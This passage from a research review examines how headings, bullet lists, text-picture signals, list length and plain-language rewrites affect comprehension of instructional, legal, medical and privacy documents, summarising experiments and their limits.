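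We can't tell from the experiment what visible layout contributed, because the researchers used both headings and wording to make the text more coherent. They included connectives and explanations that the other versions lacked. So the result doesn't mean that experts learn more when an editor deletes only the headings.

McNamara and colleagues think the gaps helped because they forced knowledgeable readers to work out the connections for themselves. Kalyuga suggests instead that the added explanations were redundant for those readers and took up their attention. Both accounts predict that knowledgeable readers will do better with the shorter text.

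A later experiment makes the first explanation more plausible. In *Reversing the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, O'Reilly and McNamara (2007) gave 143 college students a text about cell division that either spelled out the connections between ideas or left some of them implicit. Among students with high prior knowledge, less skilled readers benefited from the gaps, while skilled readers did better when the connections were explicit. If redundant explanations were the problem, they should also hinder skilled readers who know the subject. If gaps help by prompting people to think, skilled readers may not need the prompt because they make connections anyway. This resembles the earlier finding that students trained to outline a text mentally got much the same benefit as students given headings.

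But O'Reilly and McNamara found this pattern only on questions about what the text stated. If the gaps led readers to make connections, as they seemed to in 1996, the pattern should have been clearest on inference questions. The explicit text helped students who knew little with inference questions, but not with questions about stated facts. Prior knowledge mattered in both experiments, but the results differ on which kind of question it matters for.

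*Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* describes a more recent test with broader reading tasks. In preliminary analyses, people with more prior knowledge scored better, but making connections in the text more explicit had no overall effect. Novices could still have gained while experts lost by the same amount, but this result gives no reason to leave gaps deliberately.

Editing Research suggests that educational writers could use fewer words such as "therefore", so that students make the connections themselves. This is risky unless the writer knows that the students can do it. A novice will miss the point of the passage if the writer guesses wrong, and even a skilled expert may learn more from the explicit version.

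This research also suggests that a common kind of formatting, bullet points that leave out the links between ideas, could fail the readers who need help most. The bulleted tablet instructions had clear headings but didn't explain that staying upright helps avoid a burnt throat. A nurse could supply that reason from memory, but a new patient probably couldn't. Headings help a novice see what a text covers, but they don't make up for missing explanations of how its parts fit together. No experiment described here compared nurses with patients on such a text, but the results of McNamara and colleagues give good reason to expect this difference.

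### Coloured links between words and pictures

Most research on prior knowledge and signals concerns lessons with pictures. A chemistry textbook might print "water particles" in the same colour as the particles in the diagram, so students can match them without searching. In *Signaling Text-Picture Relations in Multimedia Learning*, Richter (2016) reports a meta-analysis, carried out with Scheiter and Eitel, of 27 studies of signals like this, with 2,464 participants. The average effect on comprehension and transfer was *r* = 0.17.

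Here *r* is the correlation between having the signals and scoring well. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. The correlation was 0.19 for learners with low or medium prior knowledge and −0.08 for learners with high prior knowledge, though the latter was not reliably different from zero.

The estimate for knowledgeable learners comes from only four comparisons, against 39 for the others. That would be weak evidence if the four studies differed from the rest in some other way, such as having worse signals. But each of those studies also tested a less knowledgeable group, so we can compare the two groups within each study:

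| Study | *r*, less knowledgeable | *r*, more knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
| Biology animation, 99 university students | 0.15 | −0.26 |
| Physics lesson, 297 school pupils | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| Physics lesson, 250 school pupils | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Biology text with pictures, 34 university students | 0.29 | −0.07 |

The less knowledgeable group gained more in all four, by similar amounts. This is better evidence of a difference between the groups than the pooled averages are, but it doesn't establish that signals harm experts. *How the Poor Get Richer* (Richter, Wehrle and Scheiter, 2021) later found that signals linking text to graphs helped students with low prior knowledge but not those with high prior knowledge.

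Signals that experts don't need may do them little harm. Scheiter and Eitel gave some novices signals that linked words to the wrong parts of a picture. The novices looked at the signals at first, then ignored them, and their learning didn't suffer. If novices can learn to ignore useless signals, experts probably can too.

However, readers who know less don't always gain more. Seufert's study, the smallest in the table, originally had three levels of prior knowledge. According to Kalyuga, the students at the lowest level couldn't use the help because they lacked the basic concepts. Headings probably have the same limit, because a heading like "Osmotic pressure" can't help readers recall what they know about the topic if they have never heard of it.

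Like the pooled signalling effects, the average of 0.17 is not an estimate for headings or bold type on a page of text, because all of these signals connect words with pictures.

### Age and reading skill

Children often know less about a subject than adults and usually read less well, so when a study compares the two groups, it is hard to tell which difference matters. The experiment on definitions has this problem because it compared university students with fifth-graders. Kalyuga also describes two experiments in which all the students were in eighth grade. Students from remedial classes in English as a second language did slightly better with definitions above the words (*d* = 0.13), while more knowledgeable students did better with the glossary (*d* = −0.53). Age can't explain that difference, but skill in reading English might.

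Children also benefit from explicit connections, as the junior high school students did with the biology text, but they probably need more than a few added linking words, because a word like "therefore" shows that one fact follows from another without explaining why. Textbooks are often loosely organised and assume knowledge that their readers lack, according to *Text Coherence, Reading Ability and Scientific Understanding* (2017). McNamara and colleagues, who studied fourth-graders in *Comprehension challenges in the fourth grade*, concluded that adding cues to how sentences connect, without adding explanations, is unlikely to be enough to help young readers understand a difficult text.

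None of this establishes that poor readers in general gain more from headings than good readers do. Lorch considered that question open in 1989. O'Reilly and McNamara found that among knowledgeable college students, less skilled readers did better when the text gave them less help.

### How the choice of readers changes the average

If a layout helps only novices, its average effect depends on how many novices take the test. Suppose a tax office tests two versions of a guide for self-employed people, one with headings and one without. Beginners average 56 marks out of 100 with headings and 50 without, while accountants average 80 with either version. The standard deviation within each group is 10 marks.

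| Readers tested | Average, plain | Average, headings | Gain | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All beginners | 50 | 56 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 90% beginners | 53 | 58.4 | 5.4 | 0.42 |
| Half beginners | 65 | 68 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 10% beginners | 77 | 77.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| All accountants | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

A beginner gains six marks in every row. With equal numbers of beginners and accountants, the average gain halves to three marks, but *d* falls by more than two-thirds, because scores are much more spread out when both groups take the same test. An experiment with 50 readers from this mix per version would miss the effect about 85% of the time, and the tax office might conclude that headings don't matter.

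Real experiments are more likely to have the opposite bias. Richter points out that most studies of signals use learners with low prior knowledge, who have more room to improve. Prinz-Weiß and König found that question headings had a large effect on comprehension, but they also chose topics their students knew very little about. Their result is relevant to someone asking a chatbot what El Niño is, but has little relevance to a climate scientist asking about a detail of ocean circulation.

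If adding headings doesn't change a scientist's comprehension score, the headings may have made no difference to how well the scientist understood the answer, or the questions may have been so easy that anyone in the field would get them right. To tell which, experimenters need questions that are difficult even for experts. They also need to test what people know before they read, so that they can report novices' and experts' results separately.

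## Should lists and sections be kept to about seven items?

There is no good reason to limit a list to seven items when readers can look at it for as long as they like. The number comes from experiments on what people can remember or identify without anything to refer to. George Miller, the psychologist who made it famous, rejected its use as a limit for printed text. Keeping a list short does matter when people have to remember it.

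### Where the advice comes from

The CDC advises limiting lists to seven items. Yoast, a company that sells software for web writers, makes a stronger claim in its guide *The psychology of scannable content and bullet points*. The guide claims that a "7±2 rule" explains why bullet points work so well, because people can hold five to nine items in working memory and good lists stay within that limit. Yoast cites no experiment in which readers understood a list of seven items better than a list of twelve.

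The advice is much older than the web. Companies have used Information Mapping, a commercial method for structuring business documents, since 1972. The company behind it says Miller's research led Robert Horn, who created the method, to a "chunking principle" that writers should present information in groups of seven items, plus or minus two. The company's training material applies the principle at every level of a document, and lowers the limit to between four and six items on a screen.

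To convince audiences, the company shows them a slide full of words for 20 seconds, removes it, and asks them to write down what they remember. Most people manage five to nine words. But the demonstration depends on removing the slide, because people could copy out every word if it stayed up.

### What Miller measured

Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) discussed two limits that both seemed to be near seven. One was the span of absolute judgment, the number of levels of something that people can tell apart when presented with one at a time. In an experiment by Pollack, listeners heard single tones and identified each by number. They made no mistakes with two or three different tones, but often did with five or more.

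Miller expressed this limit in bits. Choosing correctly among *N* equally likely alternatives takes log₂ *N* bits. Pollack's listeners levelled off at about 2.5 bits however many tones he used, which means they could reliably identify only about six pitches (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7). For loudness, saltiness, the size of squares and other simple qualities, the average was about 6.5 levels, with a range from 3 to 15.

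This limit applies to things that differ in only one respect. When tones varied in six respects, including pitch, loudness and duration, listeners could identify about 150. The items in a written list differ in wording and meaning, so readers won't confuse them as listeners might confuse two similar pitches.

The other limit was the span of immediate memory. People heard a list at one item per second and repeated it back, managing about nine binary digits (0s and 1s) or five one-syllable words. Miller had expected this span to be a fixed number of bits too. People can usually recall seven decimal digits, which carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits each and about 23 in total. If 23 bits were the limit, people should have remembered only two or three words drawn at random from 1,000, since each carries about 10 bits. They remembered five, which suggested that memory depends mainly on the number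 of items and much less on the information in each.

Miller therefore concluded that the two limits were different, and called it a "fundamental mistake" to treat them as one process. He suspected that the repeated appearance of seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

In 1998, an editor named Mark Halpern wrote to Miller because his director had ordered that lists and procedures in their manuals have no more than seven items, or perhaps nine. Tufte (2003) reproduces the reply in *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*. Miller wrote that neither limit had anything to do with how much printed text a person can comprehend, and that nothing in his paper justified dropping any of the ten commandments.

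### Is the real number four?

Psychologists have since revised the memory limit downwards. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed experiments that stopped people from rehearsing items or combining them into groups. In some, people had to repeat a single word over and over so that they couldn't silently rehearse the list. Adults in these experiments could hold about four chunks on average.

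One common test shows people several coloured squares for a moment, then a blank screen, then the squares again. They have to say whether one particular square has changed colour. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, give the formula that Cowan used to estimate capacity from this test. Suppose someone remembers *k* of the *N* squares. They know the answer with probability *k*/*N*, and otherwise guess "changed" with some probability *g*. Their chance of correctly reporting a change, *H*, and of correctly reporting no change, *C*, are then

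$$H = \frac{k}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)g, \qquad C = \frac{k}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)(1 - g)$$

Adding the two removes *g* and leaves

$$k = N(H + C - 1)$$

A person who sees eight squares and is right 75% of the time in both cases has a *k* of 8 × 0.5 = 4. Young adults often average between three and four.

The estimate of four items is widely accepted but not settled. Morra and colleagues point to other tasks on which adults score about six. They also found that estimates from the coloured squares rose when people saw the squares for five seconds instead of 0.12, probably because the extra time let people group them.

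Replacing the seven-item rule with a four-item rule would be a mistake. Cowan excluded experiments in which the items stayed visible during recall, because people could refresh their memory by looking again. A list on a page also stays visible, so someone on the ninth step of a recipe can look back at the first eight instead of having to remember them.

Readers still need working memory to understand a page, because they have to hold ideas in mind to connect them. But the load depends on how many ideas they must combine at once. For example, connecting the second item in a list with the eleventh means combining two items, even though eight others lie between them.

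### What counts as a chunk

Cowan defines a chunk as a set of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. His example is the string *fbicbsibmirs*. Someone who recognises the American organisations FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has four chunks to remember instead of twelve separate letters.

Spaces would make the names easier to notice. *How should we measure chunks?* (Gilchrist, 2015) counts grouping by visual features such as closeness as a kind of chunking, so layout can matter. But *xqv rtk plw zdm* is much harder to remember than *fbi cbs ibm irs*, even with the same spacing, because the reader has nothing in memory that turns each group of letters into a single unit.

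Miller reports that building such units can take a lot of practice. His colleague Sidney Smith taught people to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 000 became 0. After five or ten minutes of study, they remembered more binary digits than before, but fewer than expected from the number of new names they could remember. Smith then drilled himself until the renaming was nearly automatic. He could remember 12 of the new names, which represented 36 binary digits when he used groups of three.

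A writer therefore can't count chunks by counting bullets. "Bleed the radiators" may be one chunk for a plumber, but a new homeowner has to find the key, open the valve, wait for water and close it again. Even an accurate count wouldn't fully predict how much readers remember. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes experiments by Cowan and his colleagues in which recall tended to fall as lists got longer, even when the number of chunks stayed the same.

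### Tests with menus

Website menus are a more direct test, because a designer can put many links on a few pages or a few links on many pages. Larson and Czerwinski (1998), in *Web Page Design*, expected short-term memory to matter. They built three sites with 512 encyclopedia topics each and asked 19 experienced web users to find eight topics on each site. Every search was for one of the 128 topics that appeared on all three sites.

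| Links per page, from the top level down | Average search time | "Lostness" score | People who ranked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, then 8, then 8 | 58 seconds | 0.63 | 6 |
| 16, then 32 | 36 seconds | 0.38 | 2 |
| 32, then 16 | 46 seconds | 0.49 | 11 |

The lostness score measures detours and repeat visits, and a score above 0.5 means people were lost. People took significantly longer and had significantly higher lostness scores on the site with eight links per page than on either of the other sites. This happened even though someone who made no mistakes would have had at most 24 links to read on that site, compared with 48 on either of the others.

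This doesn't show that longer lists are better in themselves, because the site with the shortest lists also had an extra level and vaguer top links. A person looking for "Condor" there had to choose "Life Sciences" before reaching "Birds", which was already on the top page of the site with 32 links.

People with better memory spans were slightly faster overall (*r* = −0.27), but with only 19 people the difference could easily be chance, so the experiment can't rule out a role for memory. In a later chapter, *Cognition and the Web*, Czerwinski and Larson (2002) concluded that short-term memory did not appear to be important for choosing links and that good labels mattered far more.

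Older menu experiments seem more favourable to the rule. *Modeling Information Navigation* (Craig Miller and Remington, 2004) reports that people consistently searched unordered lists fastest with about eight choices per page. However, a simple calculation can produce a similar number without assuming any limit on memory.

The best length for a list of links depends on how long it takes to read a link and to open a page. Suppose people read links one at a time until they reach the right one, on average about halfway down. If reading a link takes half a second and opening a page takes two seconds, three pages of eight links take 3 × (4.5 × 0.5 + 2), or about 13 seconds, while a page of 16 followed by a page of 32 takes 16.5. If opening a page takes ten seconds, the totals become about 37 and 32.5, so the longer lists are faster. Miller and Remington cite a similar analysis by Lee and MacGregor,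 which put the best number anywhere from 4 to 13.

Differences in label clarity probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. In one of the older experiments, people chose a wrong link less than 1% of the time, while Larson and Czerwinski's users often had to go back. Miller and Remington simulated both situations and found that an extra level is efficient when its labels are clear but slows the search when they mislead. In their test with people, ratings of label quality accounted for 58% of the variation in search times. They advise designers to use the most reliable labels, even if that means giving up the "optimal" number of links.

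A bulleted list shows all its items at once, so the closest comparison is a menu that fits on one screen. Snowberry, Parkinson and Sisson tested one with 64 items. When the items were in random order, the single screen had no advantage over menus with several levels. When the researchers grouped the items into categories, people found them faster and more accurately on the single screen, even after practice. A writer with 20 items would therefore do better to group them under clear labels than to cut the list to seven. These experiments measured search, though, and didn't test whether people understood the items.

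Comments on Tufte's page quote two editions of a well-known textbook on organising websites that give opposite advice. The 1998 edition recommended the seven-plus-or-minus-two rule for menus, but the 2002 edition told readers not to follow it, because the right number of links depends on how well people can scan a page.

### When people have to remember the list

Length matters more when people can't look back. A caller who hears ten options from a telephone menu has to remember the promising ones while listening to the rest. Czerwinski and Larson tested telephone services that read out information, and found that people could easily get a weather report or a share price, but that email was harder. The researchers thought people might listen to five messages in a row, but not fifty.

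The same problem arises with a doctor's instructions, or with emergency steps that people carry out away from the page. Even when the doctor in the chest-pain video announced his topics, students remembered only about eight of his 28 items. Giving patients fewer items and putting the urgent ones where they are hard to miss would be sensible, but a written copy would help more than cutting the list to exactly seven. How many items are too many also depends on how familiar they are. A nurse might remember a dozen routine steps as one procedure, while four unfamiliar drug names could be too many for a patient.

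### Dividing a lesson into parts

Better evidence supports dividing a lesson into meaningful parts. In research on segmenting, a narrated animation or similar lesson stops after each part, and the learner usually decides when to continue. Pooled results from 88 comparisons show small to medium gains in retention and transfer (by convention, a *d* of roughly 0.2 to 0.5). Learners also experienced less mental load. The gains appeared even when the lesson set the length of the pauses.

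An animation keeps moving while a learner is still working out the previous step, so pausing it between segments gives the learner time that the continuous version doesn't. Readers of a page can already stop wherever they like, so the gain from segmenting animated lessons isn't evidence for cutting paragraphs into bullets. The segmented lessons also took longer, and some of the gain may come from the extra time.

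The pauses may help by showing where one part of an explanation ends and the next begins. Paragraph breaks or headings could do the same on a page. But each part has to be coherent. A lesson on the heart might pause after explaining how a valve closes. If a writer puts "the valve closes" in one bullet and "blood pushes back against it" in another, the break falls in the middle of that explanation.

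## Do plain-language rewrites help readers of legal, government and medical documents?

Plain-language rewrites often help people understand official documents, and the clearest gains come from simpler words and sentences. New layouts can make a document easier to search and more pleasant to use, but there is little evidence that layout alone improves understanding. Neither change helps people much if they barely read the document.

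### What a rewrite changes

Editors who rewrite a lease or a medicine leaflet in plain language usually change more than how it is divided into parts. *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* summarises US government guidelines, which call for simpler words, simpler and shorter sentences, the active voice, the present tense and a focus on what readers want to know. The International Plain Language Federation's definition, quoted in *Clear, easy, plain, and simple as keywords for text simplification*, also covers structure and design. It requires a text to be clear enough for its intended readers to find what they need, understand it and use it.

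Readers can find information without understanding it, or understand it without acting on it. A patient might find the warning about blood thinners in a painkiller leaflet without realising that it applies to the tablets they take every morning. Another patient might understand the warning and take the painkiller anyway. Satisfaction is a separate outcome, since either patient might be satisfied with the leaflet.

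Some rewrites change only the wording. Randall (2019) quotes a traditional jury instruction: "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." In 2003, California replaced it with "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember" (quoted in *Tackling Legalese*, 2014). The new version replaces abstract nouns with verbs and drops the double negative. It has no formatting and is one word longer than the original, so if jurors understand it better, neither layout nor brevity can be the reason.

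Most rewrites change wording and layout together, so comparing the old and new versions can't show which change helped. Suppose a council rewrites its parking-fine notice with shorter sentences, headings and a bulleted list of grounds for appeal. With the old notice, 50% of drivers can work out whether they have grounds to appeal, and with the new one 64% can. To separate the two effects, the council would also need to test the old wording in the new layout and the new wording in the old layout. If 52% of drivers succeed when only the layout changes and 61% when only the wording changes, the wording accounts for most of the improvement. None of the studies described here tested all four versions.

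### Simpler words and sentences

Jury instructions are a good test of wording because jurors usually hear them. Charrow and Charrow's 1979 experiments were, according to The Jury Expert (2015), the first empirical psycholinguistic study of standard jury instructions. People called for jury service listened to recorded instructions and explained each one in their own words. Charrow and Charrow then rewrote the instructions, and listeners explained the new versions more accurately. A juror may understand an instruction but struggle to restate it, though that applies to both versions.

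Jurors have to apply the law to a case as well as understand it. In *Toward Criminal Jury Instructions that Jurors Can Understand*, Severance, Greene and Loftus (1984) found that college students struggled to understand and apply standard criminal instructions. They reworded the instructions on reasonable doubt, criminal intent and limits on the use of evidence about earlier convictions. Judges rated the new versions positively, and the researchers concluded that rewording could help juries understand and apply the law.

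Masson and Waldron (1994), in *Comprehension of legal contracts by non-experts*, redrafted contracts in three stages to find out which changes matter. They first removed or replaced archaic and redundant terms, then simplified the words and sentence structure, and finally defined legal terms or replaced them with simpler ones. People without legal training paraphrased the contracts and answered questions about them. Simpler words and sentences reliably improved comprehension, but it remained very low. Readers' mistakes suggested that some legal concepts were hard in themselves and sometimes conflicted with what people already believed.

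Sentence structure may be a bigger obstacle than vocabulary. Here is an invented clause from a lease:

> The tenant, if the landlord, having received written notice of a repair, fails to complete it within 14 days, may deduct the cost from the rent.

Linguists call this centre-embedding, because one clause sits in the middle of another. The reader has to keep "the tenant" in mind until "may deduct" finally arrives. A plainer version avoids that:

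> The tenant must tell the landlord about the repair in writing. If the landlord does not complete it within 14 days, the tenant may deduct the cost from the rent.

A bold heading such as "Repairs" would help a tenant find either version, but it wouldn't bring the two halves of the first sentence closer together.

Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, analysed about 10 million words. They found far more centre-embedded clauses, rare jargon, passive verbs and unusual capitalisation in contracts than in other kinds of English (including film scripts, newspaper articles and academic papers, according to MIT News). In two experiments with 184 people, readers recalled and understood less of a contract when it contained these features. Martínez (2024), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*,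 reports that centre-embedding was among the most harmful features, and attributes much of the difficulty to the load on working memory.

That seems to conflict with Masson and Waldron, who blamed unfamiliar concepts for much of what their readers got wrong. A later experiment, described in Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*, helps to separate the two explanations because it tested 105 US lawyers, who already know the concepts. On average, lawyers recalled 45% of contracts written in legalese and people without legal training recalled 38%, according to Gizmodo. MIT News reports that the lawyers' recall rose to more than 50% with simplified versions, so the wording affected recall roughly as much as a legal education did. But recall is a poor test of whether someone understands a concept, and Gibson says that lawyers were much better than other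 people at understanding the contracts and answering questions about them. Both explanations are probably right, because tangled sentences make a contract harder for everyone, and lay readers may also not know concepts such as indemnity.

Added explanations seemed to hinder knowledgeable readers in some experiments. There is less reason to expect simpler sentence structure to hinder lawyers, because it adds nothing they might find redundant.

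A plain-language rewrite can help readers even when it is longer than the original. In *Beyond Readability*, researchers rewrote a doctor's visit notes to connect the ideas more clearly, which increased the length from 326 words to 1,219. Readers recalled significantly more from the long version than from the original notes, alone or with a dictionary. The same approach did not clearly help with a document about a clinical trial. Median recall rose only from 9.0 ideas to 10.5, and the error rate stayed the same.

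### The label on a packet of aspirin

Since 1999, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required a standard Drug Facts label on medicines sold without a prescription. It has fixed headings in a fixed order, bullets, lines between sections and very short phrases. The FDA wanted the label to be appealing, easy to search, understand and remember, and useful for organising decisions about a medicine.

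Ryan and Costello-White (2017), in *Does the Drug Facts Label for nonprescription drugs meet its design objectives?*, tested whether the label met these aims with 94 undergraduates and included 82 of them in the analysis. One group read a copy of the aspirin label. A second read the same facts in full sentences, with the label's headings above the paragraphs and repeated words linking one sentence to the next. A third read sentences like these in random order, without headings.

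| | Drug Facts label | Cohesive prose with headings | Scrambled prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 613 | 1,017 | 993 |
| Approximate reading time | 4 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Deliberate spelling errors noticed (of 26) | 15.0 | 18.3 | 17.2 |
| Facts found in five minutes (of 23) | 10.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Facts recalled, from a set of 30 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

In the search test, students had to find and circle the word missing from statements, such as one about what vomiting blood is a sign of. They did much better with the label and the cohesive prose than with the scrambled prose, and the small difference between the label and the cohesive prose was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that headings alone may explain the label's advantage over the scrambled prose, which would agree with the earlier search experiments. The order of the facts could also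 have helped, because scrambling removed both the headings and the order.

The label beat cohesive prose by 0.9 facts, or about 0.24 standard deviations. With fewer than 30 students per version, the experiment would miss even a true effect of half a standard deviation more than half the time, so it can't show that bullets are useless for search. But it suggests that they add much less than headings and a sensible order.

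Recall did not differ reliably among the three versions, which is surprising because the scrambled prose had no useful organisation. Ryan and Costello-White think that linking the sentences didn't help because the links only repeated words and didn't show how one fact caused or depended on another, which is the kind of connection that helps people remember a story. One result does favour the label, whose readers remembered about as much after four minutes as the others did after seven.

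To test understanding, the researchers had students rate 30 claims about aspirin before and after reading, on a scale from 1 (definitely feels false) to 6 (definitely feels true). All three versions strengthened belief in claims that the label supported, by an average of 0.62 points. None reduced belief in claims that the label contradicted, such as that aspirin belongs in the refrigerator, and belief in those claims rose by an average of 0.04 points. But the researchers told students to go with their gut feeling and not to try to remember the label, so some may have known the right answer and not used it. The test measured how far reading changed intuitions, and a stricter test of understanding might have shown differences between the versions.

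Students rated the label and the cohesive prose as better organised, less demanding and more authoritative than the scrambled prose, but not significantly easier to understand. How understandable they rated a text didn't predict how much it changed their beliefs.

The FDA's own guidance differs in letting people look at the label while they answer questions. Some questions only test whether people can find information, while others require them to apply it. For example, a study of an emergency contraceptive asked whether a woman had used it correctly if she took it a week after unprotected sex. Catlin and Brass (2018) reviewed the research in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* and concluded that readers have difficulty understanding complex information on the Drug Facts label when they must combine several parts of it. A standard layout helps people find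 each part, but they still have to combine the parts themselves, as they would with a medication list.

### New formats for privacy policies

Méndez and Such (2026) tested more elaborate designs for privacy policies in *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*. They recruited 600 adults in the UK and analysed results from 454, having excluded the others mostly for failing attention checks or seeming to answer at random. Each person saw the policy of either OpenAI (about 2,900 words) or TikTok (about 6,500 words) in one of five formats: the official text; "scrollytelling", which placed the text beside an animation that advanced as the reader scrolled; an interactive table modelled on a food label, with types of data in the rows and their uses in the columns; the same table with a link below it to the full text; or an interactive chart.

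Everyone had to spend at least 90 seconds with the policy. They then judged eight statements true or false, and could look back at the policy while answering. Four statements were about facts, such as whether the company collects location data. The other four required interpretation, such as whether the police can obtain all of a user's data.

| Format | Correct answers | Confidence (of 5) | Time spent on questions | Perceived clarity (of 5) |
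|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official text | 73.6% | 3.82 | 245 seconds | 2.94 |
| Text with scrolling animation | 75.5% | 3.78 | 239 seconds | 3.45 |
| Interactive table | 78.1% | 3.97 | 279 seconds | 3.37 |
| Table with link to full text | 75.6% | 3.75 | 281 seconds | 3.40 |
| Interactive chart | 72.7% | 3.80 | 328 seconds | 3.43 |

All five groups scored above the 50% or so expected from guessing, so they all learned or found something. People with the table were slightly but reliably more accurate and more confident than people with the scrolling version. The scrolling version and the official text did not differ reliably on either measure. Accuracy was slightly higher for one of the two in the paper's model and for the other in its table of averages. People with the chart took significantly longer to answer the questions than people with the text or the animation, but did not get more of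 them right.

People found the animation clearer and more engaging than the official text, and reported less mental effort. Perceived clarity rose by half a point, but accuracy did not reliably improve. This pattern is common when people judge layouts.

People's accuracy depended far more on which company's policy they read than on its format. The odds of a correct answer were almost five times as high for TikTok's policy as for the other company's, although TikTok's is more than twice as long. The questions may explain this gap better than the quality of the writing, because the same statement could be true of one company and false of the other, and so harder to judge for one of them. The choice of questions can easily affect scores more than a difference in layout does.

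The official text already had section headings, which could have helped people look things up. The experiment therefore tests whether tables and animation improve on an ordinary formatted document, and it provides little evidence about the effect of removing the headings.

Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Economic Curves*, measured something that the true-or-false questions could not, which is whether people make better decisions. They paid 300 people to accept or reject the privacy policies of hypothetical apps. Before each decision, a participant saw five "red flags" to avoid, such as the use of GPS location. A policy was worth accepting if it contained no more than two of them. Rejecting a policy gave a 50% chance of winning $8. Accepting a good one raised that chance by an amount *d*, and accepting a bad one lowered it by the same amount. Half of the policies were good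 on average, so a person who decided correctly with probability *A* had an overall chance of winning of

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{2} + d\left(A - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

At the highest stakes, *d* was 0.5. If the clearer text raised a reader's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the reader would win 65% of the time instead of 60%, which would be worth an extra 40 cents per decision.

The researchers put each practice on its own line in a short sentence in some policies, and put two or three practices in each long, legalistic paragraph in others. They also varied whether the policies covered only the five relevant practices or added ten irrelevant ones. Participants decided more accurately with the succinct versions and with the versions that had nothing irrelevant. Irrelevant practices reduced accuracy more than wordiness did, since people were more accurate with five practices in wordy paragraphs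 than with fifteen in short, separate lines.

The two problems also led to different mistakes. Irrelevant items made people reject more good policies, while wordy paragraphs made them accept more bad ones. Neither problem increased the other kind of mistake. Wordiness should worry a regulator more, because it leads people to agree to things they want to avoid.

The succinct version changed both the wording and the layout, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the separate lines. Its result on irrelevant items is less confounded but harder to apply, because a company writing one policy for millions of people doesn't know which five practices each reader cares about, as the experimenters did. A practice that most readers could ignore may matter to some of them. Headings could help by letting people skip what they don't need, although Bucher and colleagues made participants scroll through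 the whole policy.

Formulas that estimate how easy a text is to read would not have detected the bigger problem, which was the ten irrelevant items. The Flesch score, which some US states require insurance policies to meet, uses only the length of words and sentences. It differed between the wordy and succinct versions, but the irrelevant items did not affect it.

### Mortgage forms and ignored notices

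The most encouraging test of a whole-document redesign involved US mortgage forms. In 2012 and 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that oversees consumer lending, tested new forms that combined the overlapping ones home buyers received under two laws. In its final study, more than 850 consumers answered questions about a sample loan using either the old forms or the new ones, and those using the new forms performed 29% better. This is a relative gain, so its practical value depends on how well people did with the old forms. The agency had changed the wording, order, content and layout together.

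Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) got a very different result in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*. A market research firm surveyed people about risky sexual behaviour. Before the survey, each person saw either a blank screen or one of six versions of a policy explaining what would happen to their answers (University of Chicago Law School, *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*). The versions differed in how closely they followed recommended practices such as clear titles, concrete examples, active language, good organisation and a readable font. These practices had little or no effect on whether people understood the policy, what rights they expected to have, or how willing they were to share personal information.

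Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that such disclosures fail. To guard against suspicion, he and Chilton circulated a draft of their paper before collecting the data, so they couldn't adjust their predictions to fit the results.

The results are easier to compare when grouped by outcome:

| Outcome | Improved by | No reliable improvement from |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Drug Facts label, compared with scrambled prose (Ryan and Costello-White) | The same label, compared with cohesive prose |
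| Understanding | Simpler wording in jury instructions and contracts (Charrow and Charrow; Masson and Waldron; Martínez and colleagues) | Recommended practices in privacy notices (Ben-Shahar and Chilton) |
| Finding and understanding, in one score | New mortgage forms (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau) | Scrolling animation, compared with official text (Méndez and Such) |
| Acting on the text | Succinct policies without irrelevant items (Bucher and colleagues) | Recommended practices in privacy notices |
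| Satisfaction | Scrolling animation, compared with official text | Recommended practices in privacy notices |

The privacy notices probably failed partly because people had no reason to study them. The policy stated that the researchers would sell the data, give it to insurers and not keep it secure, yet people were satisfied with it, as were those who had seen a blank screen. By contrast, the mortgage study asked people to use the forms to answer questions, and Bucher and colleagues paid people for good decisions. Outside experiments, people give such documents little attention. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites a study of more than 90,000 US households in which only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, so a better layout could not have helped the others.

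Inattention doesn't explain everything. In another experiment, described by the University of Chicago Law School, Strahilevitz and Kugler had 1,441 Americans read extracts from privacy policies about facial recognition on Facebook or automated analysis of emails by Google. Some read old versions that were too vague to make the practice clear, and others read newer, explicit ones. Although there was evidence that people had read the extracts closely, they were just as likely to think they had agreed to the practice after reading the vague version as after reading the explicit one. Strahilevitz suggests that non-lawyers judge such questions partly by what they already believe about companies.

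Similarly, the students who still thought that aspirin belongs in the refrigerator had read a label that gave the correct storage temperature but didn't mention the misconception. Ryan and Costello-White recommend naming a common misconception, saying that it is wrong and explaining why, a method that has worked in other subjects. An aspirin label might include the sentence "You don't need to keep these tablets in the refrigerator, because they are stable at room temperature." An editor who only reformats the label would have no reason to add this sentence.

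## Do readers prefer the layouts that help them most?

People tend to prefer designs that let them work faster and make fewer mistakes, but the link is too weak for preferences to replace performance tests. The link is probably weakest when people haven't used a design yet or can't see the mistakes it causes. Most of the evidence comes from studies of software, maps and military displays. Few experimenters have both asked readers which layout they like and tested what they understood.

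### How closely do liking and performance agree?

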